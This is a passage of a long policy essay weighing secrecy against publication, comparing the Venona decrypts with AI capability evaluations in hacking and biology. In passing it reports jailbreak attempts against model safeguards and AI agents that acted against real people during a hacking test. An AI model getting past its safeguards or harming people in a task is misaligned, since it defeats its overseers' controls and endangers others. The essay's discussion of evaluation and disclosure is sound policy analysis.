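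Anthropic left out the details of unrepaired flaws. For many of them it published a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a longer text. Changing one letter of the text changes the hash, and nobody can practically recover the text from the hash. When Anthropic later publishes its description of a flaw, readers can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had already written the description when it posted the hash. Until then, they have to take the company's word that the flaw is real and serious.

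Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, objected to this in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He found something odd in the data, noted that almost none of the flaws had been repaired, and complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. The independent reviews address part of his complaint, although Anthropic hired the reviewers. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. CAISI later scored Mythos Preview well ahead of three other models, but at building attacks rather than finding flaws.

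The company also publishes a count of the flaws it reports to maintainers. According to Openwall (2026), it had reported 1,596 by 22 May, of which 97 (6 percent) had been fixed. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087, of which 629 (12 percent) had been fixed. Its models had by then found 37,966 possible flaws, most of which no human had reviewed. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these to maintainers. Its other reports had gone out without outside review. Other people had already reported some of the 4,147 confirmed flaws that Anthropic had not, and the company attributes much of the backlog to a lack of capacity.

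In June the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected defenders. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though UK AISI had made progress towards one. After the export-control order interrupted access to both models, the company widened its programme for defenders, and in October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals. The public has known about the model's full abilities since April, and the company has managed the danger mostly by controlling who can use them.

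### Dangerous findings about AI in biology

Anthropic reported its biology results in the same June announcement. In one evaluation, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Dyno Therapeutics, which had developed the test candidates, had not published the experimental results, so the models could not have memorised them. Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models for the task, but they outperformed specialised protein models. The announcement leaves out the sequences and the prompts.

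Another study tested whether Mythos 5 could design proteins that might become drugs. The model had specialist software but no human help. It chose where on each target the protein should attach, ran the design tools and recovered from its own failures. It matched or beat skilled human operators and produced strong candidates for nine of the 14 targets. Anthropic was still investigating those candidates.

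These results are useful for medicine, but Anthropic warned that the ability to redesign a viral shell could also help someone design a dangerous virus. The evidence for that danger is indirect, because shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this kind of virus and neither study tested whether the model could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic still decided to pass most biology questions sent to Fable 5 to the weaker model.

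The three kinds of hazard apply to both fields:

| Hazard | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A sequence or laboratory method that a model produced | An unrepaired flaw or a working attack |
| Idea | A general-purpose model can predict how a viral shell assembles | A model can find serious flaws in every major operating system |
| Attention | Naming the step in making a pathogen where a model helps most | Naming the kind of software in which a model finds the most flaws |

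Testers should almost always withhold the data, at least until there is a repair. The harm from publishing an idea or drawing attention to an ability depends largely on who can use the model. If the developer still controls access, an attacker who reads about a dangerous ability can do little with it. If the model is public but runs on the developer's computers, the developer can tighten its safeguards before anyone publishes. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. A report that one of them is unusually good at a particular step in making a pathogen would direct attackers to a tool they could keep using, so testers have a strong reason to publish a general warning and leave out the step.

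### Whether defenders can learn in private

Secrecy also keeps defenders ignorant. A hospital that does not know what attackers can do with AI may put off replacing an old computer system, and a vaccine laboratory may prepare for the wrong strain. Supporters of secrecy reply that officials can warn defenders privately.

That reply is convincing when there are few defenders and officials know who they are. Only the model's developer needs to know about a jailbreak, and only the project's maintainers need to know about a software flaw. Even then, a private warning may not lead to a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they had no time to write the fixes.

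Warning defenders privately is much harder when they are scattered. The people who could have used the bird-flu details worked in laboratories and health ministries around the world, and US officials could not find a way to reach them securely. Wider sharing also makes leaks more likely. If each of 50 organisations has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. Philby read Venona translations because Washington and London had chosen to share them with the British liaison officer, the post he held.

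Many defenders, however, do not need the dangerous details. The owner of a small business needs to know that a model can now attack weakly defended networks and that it is time to install updates, but not how Kimi K3 got through a simulated network. A public warning can reach that owner, while the maintainers and the developer receive the details privately. The biosecurity board first planned to handle the bird-flu papers in the same way, but the plan failed because there was no private channel for the details. Such a channel is easier to build for a few maintainers than for the world's flu laboratories.

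A warning can be too dangerous to publish if it would give attackers an idea they did not already have. Officials would then have to rely on private warnings alone. Outsiders could not check the officials' judgement, and Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

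## Incomplete evidence, named parties and the consent of partners

The FBI never offered a Venona translation as evidence in court. On 1 February 1956 Alan Belmont, the bureau's third-ranking official, sent its leaders a memorandum advising against doing so, and they agreed. Walter and Miriam Schneir, who had written a well-known book defending the Rosenbergs, quoted it at length in *Cables Coming in From the Cold* (The Nation, 1999). They said the FBI had declassified the memo by mistake, thinking that Senator Moynihan had already cited it in a book.

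### The Belmont memorandum

Belmont expected trouble with the hearsay rule, which generally bars using a statement made outside court to prove what it asserts, because nobody can cross-examine an absent speaker. A KGB officer who cabled Moscow that an agent had handed over documents would not be in court to explain how he knew. The Schneirs add that three or four people sometimes stood between the original source and the officer who wrote the cable. Prosecutors could have tried to use the exception for statements that conspirators make to further their conspiracy, but they would have needed separate evidence that the conspiracy existed.

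If a judge had admitted the messages, prosecutors would still have had to prove whom each covername stood for. Belmont told his colleagues that the messages were mostly fragments. Some gaps were permanent because the original interception had missed part of the message. The codebreakers had to make assumptions about meaning, and they had warned the FBI that almost anything in a translation "may in the future be radically revised". Covernames were hard to identify because KGB officers gave a person's real name when they first proposed recruiting him and a covername afterwards, and the analysts seldom had the message that connected the two. The KGB also changed and reused covernames, so "Henry" might refer to different people in different months.

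Belmont gave an example of what could go wrong. One of the first messages the FBI received, dated 5 May 1944, seemed to describe an agent called ANTENNA as a 25-year-old Communist and New Yorker who had taken a course at Cooper Union in 1940 and worked for the Army Signal Corps at Fort Monmouth. Another message gave his wife's name as Ethel. The FBI found a man named Joseph Weichbrod who matched on nearly every point, including a wife named Ethel. But ANTENNA was Julius Rosenberg. When the analysts filled in more of the May message, they found that its author was asking permission to recruit someone else, Alfred Sarant, whom ANTENNA had suggested. The personal details in that message were presumably Sarant's.

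Belmont also worried that a trial might reveal to Moscow how well the Americans had done at decrypting Soviet messages. He thought defence lawyers might ask for their own experts to examine the messages, including those NSA had failed to solve.

Belmont's remaining objections were political. He predicted that, with a presidential election in 1956, Republicans would use the messages to show how many Soviet agents had worked in the government under Democratic presidents, and Democrats would accuse the FBI of having kept the information from them. He also thought Moscow would make propaganda out of American work on an ally's codes in wartime. He recognized that using the messages could support the testimony of Elizabeth Bentley, a former courier for Soviet intelligence, and might lead to the conviction of people who had escaped punishment, but he thought the risks were greater.

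### Whether weak evidence explains the secrecy

John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, historians of American Communism, write in their book *Venona* that NSA kept the messages out of court and away from the public so that Moscow would not learn the extent of the agency's success. The Schneirs call this a cover story. They read Belmont's memo as showing that the government's main problem was the poor quality of the evidence.

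Belmont's memo partly supports this view. Much of its argument concerns admissibility and identification, which would have been serious obstacles even if Moscow had known everything. But Belmont also wanted to protect the source, and he was writing about trials. A historian can use a telegram that no judge would admit, so the hearsay rule cannot explain why an NSA manager stopped Robert Louis Benson from writing even a classified history in about 1981.

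In the second volume of NSA's secret history, Benson writes that officials had always considered Venona so sensitive partly because it named people whose connection to Soviet intelligence was uncertain. Doubts about the evidence were therefore one of several real reasons for the secrecy, and the Schneirs overstate their case by treating source protection as a pretext.

The same volume shows how much the analysts never worked out. Its final count of KGB covernames, made by Howard Vincent of GCHQ, includes Soviet officers and public figures as well as suspected agents:

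| KGB office | Identified | Unidentified | Share identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 221 | 322 | 41% |
| San Francisco | 67 | 75 | 47% |
| Mexico City | 44 | 52 | 46% |
| Washington | 7 | 8 | 47% |

Most of the unidentified American covernames appeared three times or fewer, which gave investigators little evidence for identifying the agents. Benson counted about 145 Americans whom the messages showed working for Soviet intelligence. He suggested adding 100 for the agents behind the unidentified covernames, but admitted that this was a guess.

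Incomplete evidence is still a poor reason for keeping a record secret, because outsiders often have the missing information. The Venona messages suggest that Laurence Duggan of the State Department and Frank Coe of the Treasury cooperated readily with Soviet intelligence. The Nation article compares the messages with fuller KGB files that Allen Weinstein used for *The Haunted Wood*. In those files, Duggan repeatedly expresses doubts about Stalin's purges and asks for a break from meetings, and Coe believes that his information is going to the American Communist Party. Historians could make this comparison only because NSA had published the messages.

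Publication also exposed mistakes in the translations. Lowenthal (2000), in *Venona and Alger Hiss*, noticed that NSA had attributed a telegram of March 1945 to the MGB, a Soviet ministry created a year later. He obtained three versions of the translation and found that the error first appeared in the second, from 1954. The error is small, and Lowenthal was a friend of Hiss arguing on his behalf, but NSA's staff had left it uncorrected for over forty years.

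The analysts had a sensible way of reporting uncertain results to one another. They graded doubtful words from A (certain) to D (least certain) and marked which gaps might still be filled and which could not. A footnote might identify a covername as "possibly" or "probably" a given person. NSA released these markings with the text but could not make readers respect them. The Schneirs complain that Haynes and Klehr called the messages "incontestable" and read a report of a conversation as if it were a transcript.

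Venona's analysts used names and incidents from FBI files to fill gaps and identify covernames, and many of those names had come from Bentley and from Whittaker Chambers, another former Soviet agent. If a historian cites Venona as independent confirmation of Bentley's story, the argument may be partly circular. Only the history of each translation would show where this had happened, and by 1999 NSA had not released it. This is a reason to publish more of the analysts' work, or at least to let independent historians see it.

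### Errors in AI evaluations

Weak tests of AI models can also mislead, usually by making a model look less capable than it is. In April 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting flaws in short programs. The models did badly on these, and the best score was 0.05 out of 1 on tests of buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold.

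Two months later Google's Project Zero repeated the tests with models of the same generation. Its researchers let a model reason at length, browse the code, run small programs and use a debugger, much as a human expert would, and gave it several attempts. The best score rose to 1.00 on the buffer-overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder group of memory flaws. Anyone who had relied on the first results would have concluded that models of that generation could barely do these tasks, when they were quite good at them with the right tools.

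Tests can also overstate a danger when they measure only part of a task. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities. But a novice with such a model may still be unable to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making viruses, with some randomly assigned to use AI models and others only the internet. Of those with AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet.

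So few people finished the trial that it could easily have missed a modest benefit from AI, and the group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. Models have also improved a great deal since. But the gap between the written test and the laboratory results was large, and an official who saw only the written test results might have thought the danger was much closer than it was. Kimi K3's break-in to a simulated company network may also overstate the danger, because the network had no defenders.

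Both kinds of error are easier to correct than a gap in a Soviet telegram. Nobody can intercept a 1944 message again, but another team can rerun a test with better tools if it knows how the first team ran it. Project Zero could correct Meta's scores within two months because Meta had published its tests. If a government had produced the same low scores in classified tests, officials might have gone on believing them.

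How certain a finding must be depends on how it will be used. The FBI could not have secured a conviction with a Venona footnote alone, but it could use the footnote to decide whom to investigate, and in the ANTENNA case further investigation corrected the first identification. An uncertain test score is likewise enough to justify more tests or a warning to network owners, but a government needs stronger evidence to order a company to withdraw a model. Uncertainty is therefore seldom a reason to hide a result, as long as the testers publish the uncertainty and do not let others treat a lead as proof.

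### The people named in the translations

Weichbrod's case shows why such caution matters to individuals. He had done nothing but fit a description, yet if NSA had published an early translation with the FBI's tentative identification, the public would have taken him for a Soviet spy.

NSA's briefing of May 1995 lists the cases that worried the agency most. One message showed the KGB planning to recruit or otherwise use Eleanor Roosevelt, and others showed the same interest in the journalist I. F. Stone. Arthur Goldberg, later a Supreme Court justice, appeared in an important message about espionage. Edward Levi, who later became Attorney General and was the only one of the four still alive in 1995, might also be in the traffic. Benson, who wrote the summary, said that Goldberg and Levi were not spies but called the messages "a problem". He also expected readers to speculate about the missing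 words.

NSA's rule was to withhold a name if the person's association with suspected Soviet spies or sympathisers was neither well known nor widely available to the public. The legal basis was a FOIA exemption for records whose release would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy. To apply it, officials weigh the person's privacy against the public's interest in learning what the government did.

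In practice, the agencies withheld names for privacy "in very few cases", according to CIA's *Selected Venona Messages* (1996). That volume includes the message about Mrs Roosevelt and three about Stone, so the agencies decided within about a year that they could publish some of the messages that had troubled them. In the fifth and largest release, NSA withheld only one name on privacy grounds. The Soviet text did not name the person. Government analysts had supplied the name in a footnote, so publishing it would have exposed someone to suspicion based only on the analysts' inference.

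NSA restored some of the withheld names in its sixth release. It may have learned that the people had died, or found their names in print elsewhere. Other names apparently remain secret. The 2019 reprint of Benson's *The Venona Story* still includes a notice that some are missing, although it may simply be repeating an old one. Withholding a name and restoring it later is a sound approach for doubtful cases, because an agency cannot take back a name it has released.

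Oddly, the rule protected people whom nobody suspected but not those already accused, such as Alger Hiss, who was famously accused of spying. Hiss was 91 and still denying it when NSA released a translation with a footnote calling him "probably" the agent ALES. A doubtful identification can do more damage to someone already under suspicion, because readers are more inclined to believe it.

The rule also could not control how readers used the names that NSA released. Haynes and Klehr's book lists 349 people said to have had covert relationships with Soviet intelligence. One is the screenwriter Walter Bernstein, who appears under his own name in a single 1944 message as having promised to write a report on a trip to Yugoslavia. Bernstein said he never wrote a report for Soviet intelligence. In their Nation article, the Schneirs argue that the list is full of cases this weak, and they have a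 point about this one.

Benson handled the problem more carefully inside NSA. He warned at the front of his history that a name in the traffic was not certain proof of secret or illegal dealings with the Russians, and that nobody should base legal or administrative action on the book. He sometimes concealed a person's identity, even though every reader held a Top Secret clearance. He also thought most cases were fairly clear. The doubtful ones could justify removing some names, but not withholding 3,000 translations, many of which named nobody who needed protection.

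### Companies whose models fail a test

A company has a weaker claim than Weichbrod or Bernstein. It cannot lose its friends or go to prison because of a bad test score, and it has chosen to sell a product that affects other people. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in 2011, when it unanimously rejected AT&T's argument that a corporation has "personal privacy" under FOIA. A car maker cannot block the government from publishing crash-test results on the grounds that they will hurt sales, and it is hard to see why an AI developer should be able to.

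A false finding, however, can harm a company that has done nothing wrong. Suppose that testers examine 100 models, ten of which have a dangerous ability, with a test that is right 90 percent of the time. It will flag nine of the ten dangerous models and nine of the 90 harmless ones, so half of the companies named will have been named wrongly. The lost contracts might put a small company out of business, though a large one might survive.

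Model names also cause confusion, much as reused covernames did. A developer may change a model's safeguards without changing its name, or sell the same underlying model under two names, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If testers report that a model answers dangerous requests and the developer fixes the problem a week later, customers may keep avoiding the model for a flaw it no longer has. Testers should give the exact version and the test date, and correct the report if the finding proves wrong.

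But a company can defend itself far better than most people named in the telegrams could. It has its own test results and engineers who understand the model, and it can ask an outside evaluator to repeat the test. If it sees a draft before publication, it can point out mistakes. These are good reasons to delay a report by a few days or weeks, but not to withhold it, especially since the people an unsafe model might harm also have a stake in the finding.

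Some AI test records involve private individuals. When UK AISI's agents acted against real people during a hacking test, the institute could report what happened without identifying those people.

### Britain's say over Venona

NSA could not treat the translations as only American property. Benson reports that by February 1957 GCHQ had slightly more people working directly on Venona than NSA, which had twelve. Each agency placed staff in the other's unit. When Meredith Gardner was away, GCHQ analyst Geoffrey Sudbury took translations to Robert Lamphere at the FBI. In the 1960s the two agencies also gained access to Soviet telegrams that Sweden had collected, which gave a third government some claim to a say in what happened to the results.

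Intelligence services usually share information on condition that the recipient will not pass it on without permission. American classification rules support this by presuming that unauthorised disclosure of a foreign government's information damages national security. Current intelligence mattered more to NSA than the old telegrams did. NSA depended on GCHQ for such intelligence from across the world, and GCHQ might share less of it if NSA published British secrets without asking.

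That was a reasonable concern, but it justified a British veto only over material in which Britain had an interest. GCHQ kept cooperating after NSA decided to go ahead with the American portions alone. It went on reviewing messages for the later releases, and it had no objection when NSA consulted it about British citizens named in the messages that NSA itself was reviewing. This is evidence that an ally will tolerate publication that does not reveal its own secrets, but it does not show what GCHQ would have done if NSA had published the material on Donald Maclean without permission.

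### Trade secrets and voluntary access

AI companies also give the government things it could not easily get by itself, such as unreleased models, versions without safeguards and details of how a model works. They expect discretion in return, and FOIA lets the government withhold much of what they hand over. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information obtained from a person", and the law counts a company as a person.

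The Supreme Court broadened this exemption in 2019, in a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received from the food-stamp programme. Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement and held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. Under a 2016 amendment, to withhold information an agency must also foresee harm to the interest that the exemption protects, but courts disagree about what this means for business information. Officials who release the information anyway take a risk, because a separate statute makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

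The exemption covers only information "obtained from a person." In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Reserve could not use it to withhold the details of emergency loans, because the Fed had generated that information itself by making the loans. By the same reasoning, the exemption could cover a company's training methods and customer list, but not a score that CAISI produces in its own test. A report could still reveal confidential information indirectly, for example by describing an unreleased model's design, but testers can usually leave that out and publish the score.

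This distinction bears on the 28 messages about trusted partners that the White House withheld in October. The names on a customer list came from a company, but the government had at least some part in deciding which of those customers could have a model early. The exemption fits that decision much less well than it fits the names.

### Whether publication would end cooperation

Companies volunteer their unreleased models for government testing, so a company that dislikes a published result can refuse the next test. If that happened often, the government and eventually the public would know less about the most capable models. An official could reasonably accept some secrecy to avoid this.

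The available evidence suggests that companies will tolerate a fair amount of criticism. In November 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart published a joint report on their pre-release tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers reported that publicly known jailbreaks in most cases got past the safeguards they tested. A month later the institutes published a similar report on OpenAI's o1. Both companies continued to work with them, and in September 2025 Anthropic described how the institutes' testing had helped strengthen its safeguards.

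These reports came out after the models were released, and the companies had probably agreed to publication. They show only that a company will accept bad news on terms it knows in advance. Some developers might react differently to a finding that threatened a major contract.

Companies also have reasons to cooperate. NSA and the nuclear laboratories know things about attacks and weapons that no developer can learn elsewhere, and a successful government test reassures customers. Since June 2026 companies have known that the Commerce Department can use export controls to force a model off the market, which might make a developer hesitate to offend the government. UK AISI has no comparable power over American companies, yet it publishes more than CAISI and still tests their models.

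A complete withdrawal is therefore unlikely. A company could more easily give testers less time, a version with its safeguards switched on, or fewer details about how the model works. Testing would continue, but testers would find less, and outsiders might not notice. This risk is a better argument for caution than the threat of a boycott, though testers could counter it by reporting what access they had.

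It does not justify giving companies the kind of veto GCHQ had. GCHQ had helped produce the translations, and although some of them embarrassed Britain, it had no product to sell. A developer has a direct financial interest in the result of its own test. Suppose the government tests ten models, finds three dangerous, and publishes only what each developer approves. If the developers of those three refuse, the public will see only the seven reassuring reports.

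## What officials and the public lost by not knowing

The people who ran Venona kept it from much of their own government. The CIA became a partner only in 1952, five years after the FBI had learned of the project. Haynes and Klehr write that the agency received no translations until 1953. Historians still disagree about whether anyone told President Truman.

Truman was president from April 1945 to January 1953, the period when the translations could have affected the most decisions. According to Benson and Warner, by mid-November 1945 the White House already knew in outline what Soviet defectors had said about dozens of officials, including Harry Dexter White, a senior figure at the Treasury. In 1948 Truman dismissed the charges against White as a "red herring". The telegrams could have given him a reason to take the charges seriously, because they were the KGB's own reports.

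### Whether Truman knew

Senator Moynihan became convinced that nobody had told President Truman about Venona. *The Origins of McCarthyism* (Washington Examiner, 2003), by the columnist Robert Novak, recounts that Moynihan asked the FBI for its records and heard nothing until he complained to its director, Louis Freeh. Freeh's staff then found a binder of 36 Top Secret documents.

An FBI agent, Howard Fletcher, described the dispute in a memorandum of 18 October 1949. Admiral Earl Stone, who had just taken over the Armed Forces Security Agency, NSA's immediate predecessor, wanted to tell Truman and the head of the CIA what the messages contained. Brigadier General Carter Clarke, who had ordered the start of the programme in 1943, "vehemently disagreed". Clarke told the FBI that General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed with him and had said he would advise the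 president himself if the contents of any message demanded it. In his book *Secrecy: The American Experience* (1998), Moynihan took the memorandum as proof that Truman never learned of the decrypts.

The memo is weaker evidence than that, because Fletcher was recording what Clarke said Bradley had said. Bradley had also kept for himself the decision about whether to tell the president, and he had not ruled it out.

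Steven Aftergood's 1999 bulletin for the Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Acknowledges Cold War Covert Actions*, showed that some Venona information did reach the White House. On 16 October 1950, an assistant told FBI director J. Edgar Hoover in a memo that the analysts had identified the agent JURIST as White. Hoover wrote on the memo that it would be "swell" to send the substance to Admiral Sidney Souers, Truman's adviser, for the president's information. A later memo confirms that the FBI sent it the next day "in a carefully paraphrased form".

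In *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000), published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, CIA deputy historian Michael Warner accepted this finding but doubted that Souers passed the news on. Warner had searched the Truman Library in 1996 and found no trace of the intercepts. Souers did not meet Truman privately until 4 November. By then Chinese soldiers were appearing in Korea, gunmen had attacked the president's residence three days earlier, and congressional elections were three days away. Souers had even less reason to raise the matter because Hoover had been sending accusations about White since 1945 and White had died in 1948.

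In *Sacred Secrets* (2002), Jerrold and Leona Schecter argued instead that Truman knew all along. They wrote that Clarke briefed him in June 1945, that Truman thought it sounded "like a fairy story", and that Bradley kept him informed afterwards. As Novak points out, all of this comes from one man, Oliver Kirby, the former head of the Army's Russian section. Novak unfairly calls Kirby a bit player. According to *The Venona Breakthrough*, a chapter of NSA's secret history, Kirby played a very important part in controlling access to the results and dealing with the agencies that used them. But he never discussed the matter with Truman, and he was recalling events from half a century before.

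White House records show that Clarke met Truman on 4 June 1945, a day before the date the Schecters give, but not what they discussed. The Schecters' account of the conversation cannot be quite right. They write that Clarke told Truman decrypted messages had revealed a massive Soviet intelligence operation, but Meredith Gardner did not read even a phrase of a KGB message until 31 July 1946. Clarke could have told Truman that the Army was working on Soviet telegrams, but the Army had not yet found spies in them.

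Truman's staff probably received at least one fact from Venona, but Truman himself probably never understood the evidence behind it. That was a serious loss, because the FBI's other warnings were unreliable and he had no way to tell the good accusations from the bad ones. In May 1946 Hoover wrote to a confidant of the president about an "enormous Soviet espionage ring in Washington". Moynihan points out in *Chairman's Foreword*, his introduction to the secrecy commission's report, that the first name on Hoover's list was Dean Acheson, the future Secretary of State, who was not a spy. Alger Hiss and Nathan Gregory Silvermaster, whom the Venona telegrams did implicate, were well down the list.

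Haynes and Klehr think that if Truman had known of Venona, his aides would probably not have considered discrediting Elizabeth Bentley and prosecuting Whittaker Chambers for perjury. But if Kirby was right, Truman had the evidence and did not believe it, so telling him more might have achieved little.

### Secrets as property

Moynihan drew on cases like this to argue that secrecy is a form of regulation, one that controls what citizens may know rather than what they may do. The US government has published its ordinary rules in the Federal Register since the 1930s, and a 1946 law lets people challenge them. Moynihan called secrecy the "ultimate mode" of regulation because a person subject to a secrecy rule usually does not know what the government is withholding and so cannot object.

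He also argued that agencies treat secrets as assets, keeping each one until another agency offers something in return. The government becomes a market in secrets, which works badly because nobody can judge what a secret is worth before seeing it. The commission's historical appendix, *Secrecy*, applies this to Venona. The Army shared the project with Britain, which presumably gave something back, while the White House and the State Department had less to trade.

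Moynihan thought the result was far too many secrets. In 1995 officials made 21,871 original decisions to classify something as Top Secret and 374,244 derivative ones, which carried an existing marking over to new material. He doubted that almost 400,000 secrets could each cause "exceptionally grave damage" if disclosed. Counting this way is a little unfair, since 17 documents that repeat one secret count as 17 derivative decisions, but it does show how quickly a single decision to classify can spread.

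The theory explains some parts of the Venona story better than others. The Army had good reason to keep the CIA out, because the telegrams showed that Soviet agents had penetrated the Office of Strategic Services, and many people regarded the CIA as its successor. *Secrecy* itself calls that caution appropriate. Aftergood objects that, as the Belmont memorandum makes clear, the FBI kept Venona secret in 1956 out of political self-interest, not a general tendency to hoard secrets. The theory also has difficulty explaining Admiral Stone, who ran the agency that owned the secret but wanted to share it.

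The theory fits the years after 1980 much better. NSA no longer needed the translations, but no one there had anything to gain by releasing them. Until the 1993 requests, no one outside could make the agency explain itself.

Officials who keep a judgement secret also lose the chance for outsiders to correct it. *After the Fall*, the appendix's last chapter, gives the example of the Gaither Report, a Top Secret study that a panel of advisers sent President Eisenhower in 1957. The panel reported that the Soviet economy was more than a third the size of the American one and growing half as fast again. With American growth at 5.5 percent a year, the Soviet rate would be 8.25 percent. If the Soviet economy started at 35 percent of the American one, its relative size after *t* years would be

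0.35 × (1.0825 / 1.055)^*t*,

which reaches 1 after about 41 years, in 1998. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Few of the roughly 100 people who worked on the report were economists, and the government kept it Top Secret until 1973, although Senator Lyndon Johnson had asked for its release.

The report's warning about Soviet missiles leaked within weeks. It became the "missile gap" of the 1960 election, in which John F. Kennedy campaigned on a Soviet lead that did not exist. Photographs from American spy planes showed no sign of a massive build-up, but they were secret too, and Kennedy probably had not seen them. The public therefore heard the alarming estimate without the evidence against it.

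Publication gives critics a chance to find errors, but it would not necessarily have fixed the economic estimates. The CIA had made its own figures for the Soviet economy public by 1959, and most outside economists made similar mistakes.

### What the public argued about

The government kept the telegrams secret, but the accusations became public. Haynes and Klehr describe how security officials gave the names of suspected agents to political appointees and members of Congress, who passed them to journalists. Newspaper readers in the early 1950s therefore read a great deal about Soviet spies, but they had to decide whom to believe when most of the evidence came from politicians and from former agents with reasons to lie.

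Whittaker Chambers accused Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, of spying for Moscow and produced copies of government documents as evidence. A jury convicted Hiss of perjury in January 1950. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, testified in 1951 that he had given atomic secrets to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, and that his sister Ethel had typed notes for the Soviets. The government executed both Rosenbergs in June 1953. Meanwhile, Senator Joseph McCarthy accused Acheson and George Marshall, the Army's wartime chief of staff, of taking part in a vast conspiracy.

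| Person | Evidence the public had | What the translations added | What people still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julius Rosenberg | Testimony from Greenglass and other witnesses | Soviet reports on the spy ring he led | How valuable his atomic information was |
| Ethel Rosenberg | Greenglass's testimony about the typing | A Soviet report that she knew of her husband's work but did not "work" herself | Whether her help made her a spy |
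| Alger Hiss | Chambers's testimony and documents | A message about an agent called ALES, "probably" Hiss | Whether ALES was Hiss |
| Acheson and Marshall | McCarthy's accusations | Nothing against either man | Little, among historians |

The translations ended serious argument about Julius Rosenberg, but not about Ethel. *Declassified memo from US codebreaker* (Associated Press, via ABC News, September 2024) describes a handwritten memo by Gardner that the Rosenbergs' sons obtained from NSA through FOIA. Gardner concluded from a decrypted message that Ethel knew about her husband's activities but "due to illness she did not engage in the work herself". The Nation (2025), which argues for her exoneration, notes that he wrote the memo in August 1950, 11 days after her arrest.

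Her sons consider the memo proof that she was not a spy. Harvey Klehr disagrees and argues that she took an active part in her husband's network even if she never passed on secrets. Mark Kramer, a Harvard historian, told AP that Gardner's reading of the Russian was debatable and that other documents contained "damning evidence" against her. But the case made against her at trial has weakened. Greenglass admitted in 2001 that he had lied on the stand about his sister, and his grand jury testimony, which a judge unsealed after his death, did not implicate her.

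Aftergood wrote in *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, his 1999 review of Moynihan's book in Issues in Science and Technology, that the government had no valid security reason to withhold the evidence about Hiss, because Moscow had known of Venona since the late 1940s. That may be right, at least for later decades, but publication would not have settled the case. Hiss's defenders kept disputing the word "probably" after NSA released the message.

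### If the translations had come out earlier

Haynes and Klehr argue that publishing the Venona messages would probably have saved Ethel Rosenberg's life and might have saved her husband Julius's. When the Rosenbergs went on trial, the public knew of two Soviet sources inside the atomic bomb project, Greenglass and Klaus Fuchs. Fuchs was in a British prison, so American anger fell on Greenglass and Julius Rosenberg, who had recruited him. The messages revealed three more sources, two of whom the analysts had not identified. The third was Theodore Hall, a young Los Alamos physicist far more valuable than Greenglass, whom the government never prosecuted because its only direct evidence was Venona. Compared with Fuchs and these three, Greenglass would have looked like a minor spy and Julius like a less important recruiter. The messages would also have shown that Ethel was an accessory.

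The argument is more convincing for Ethel than for Julius. The telegrams would have made him seem less important as an atomic spy, but they also showed him running a productive ring of agents. One member, William Perl, gave Moscow secret research on jet aircraft, and American pilots were fighting Soviet-built jets in Korea during the trial. One judge chose the sentence, and according to *Secrecy*, he imposed death without a request from the government. Knowing more about the ring might have made him harsher.

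Whether publishing the translations would have weakened McCarthy is even harder to judge. They contained nothing against Marshall or Acheson, and after publication he could no longer have claimed that the government was hiding everything. But nearly 200 of the Americans in the telegrams appeared only under covernames that the analysts never resolved. One of them, "Source No. 19", was senior enough to meet privately with Churchill and Roosevelt at a conference in Washington in May 1943, which Marshall also attended. McCarthy could have suggested that Marshall was the source, and nobody could have disproved it from the messages. The analysts had also read too few telegrams for anyone's absence from them to prove innocence.

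Publishing everything early would have exposed some guilty people, such as Hall, but also endangered innocent ones, such as the man the FBI briefly mistook for Julius Rosenberg. *Secrecy* acknowledges this dilemma and adds that people who knew the Communist movement could have predicted that it would denounce the messages as forgeries.

The government could have published a summary instead. Moynihan imagines an announcement in early 1949 that the Soviets had stolen many of the plans for the atomic bomb and would soon have one, and that their scientists could have built it without the plans. Moscow would have learned little from this, since it knew what it had stolen. Canada had already done something similar in July 1946, when it published an official report on the spying revealed by Igor Gouzenko, a code clerk who had defected from the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. Benson and Warner write that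 the report confirmed the substance of the rumours and reduced public tolerance for Communism. An American summary would probably have informed people better about Soviet spying without making them calmer about it.

### What fifteen more years cost

By 1980 most of these decisions were long past. The Rosenbergs had been dead for 27 years, McCarthy for 23 and Truman for eight. The secrecy that followed still affected people who were trying to find out what had happened, though it was too late to affect a trial or an election of the 1950s.

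The Rosenbergs' sons, who were ten and six when the government executed their parents, spent these years arguing that both were innocent. The translations would have shown them they were wrong about their father. NSA then took until 2024 to release Gardner's memo, which supports part of their case for their mother. Robert Meeropol, the younger son, by then 77, told AP he had not expected to live to see it.

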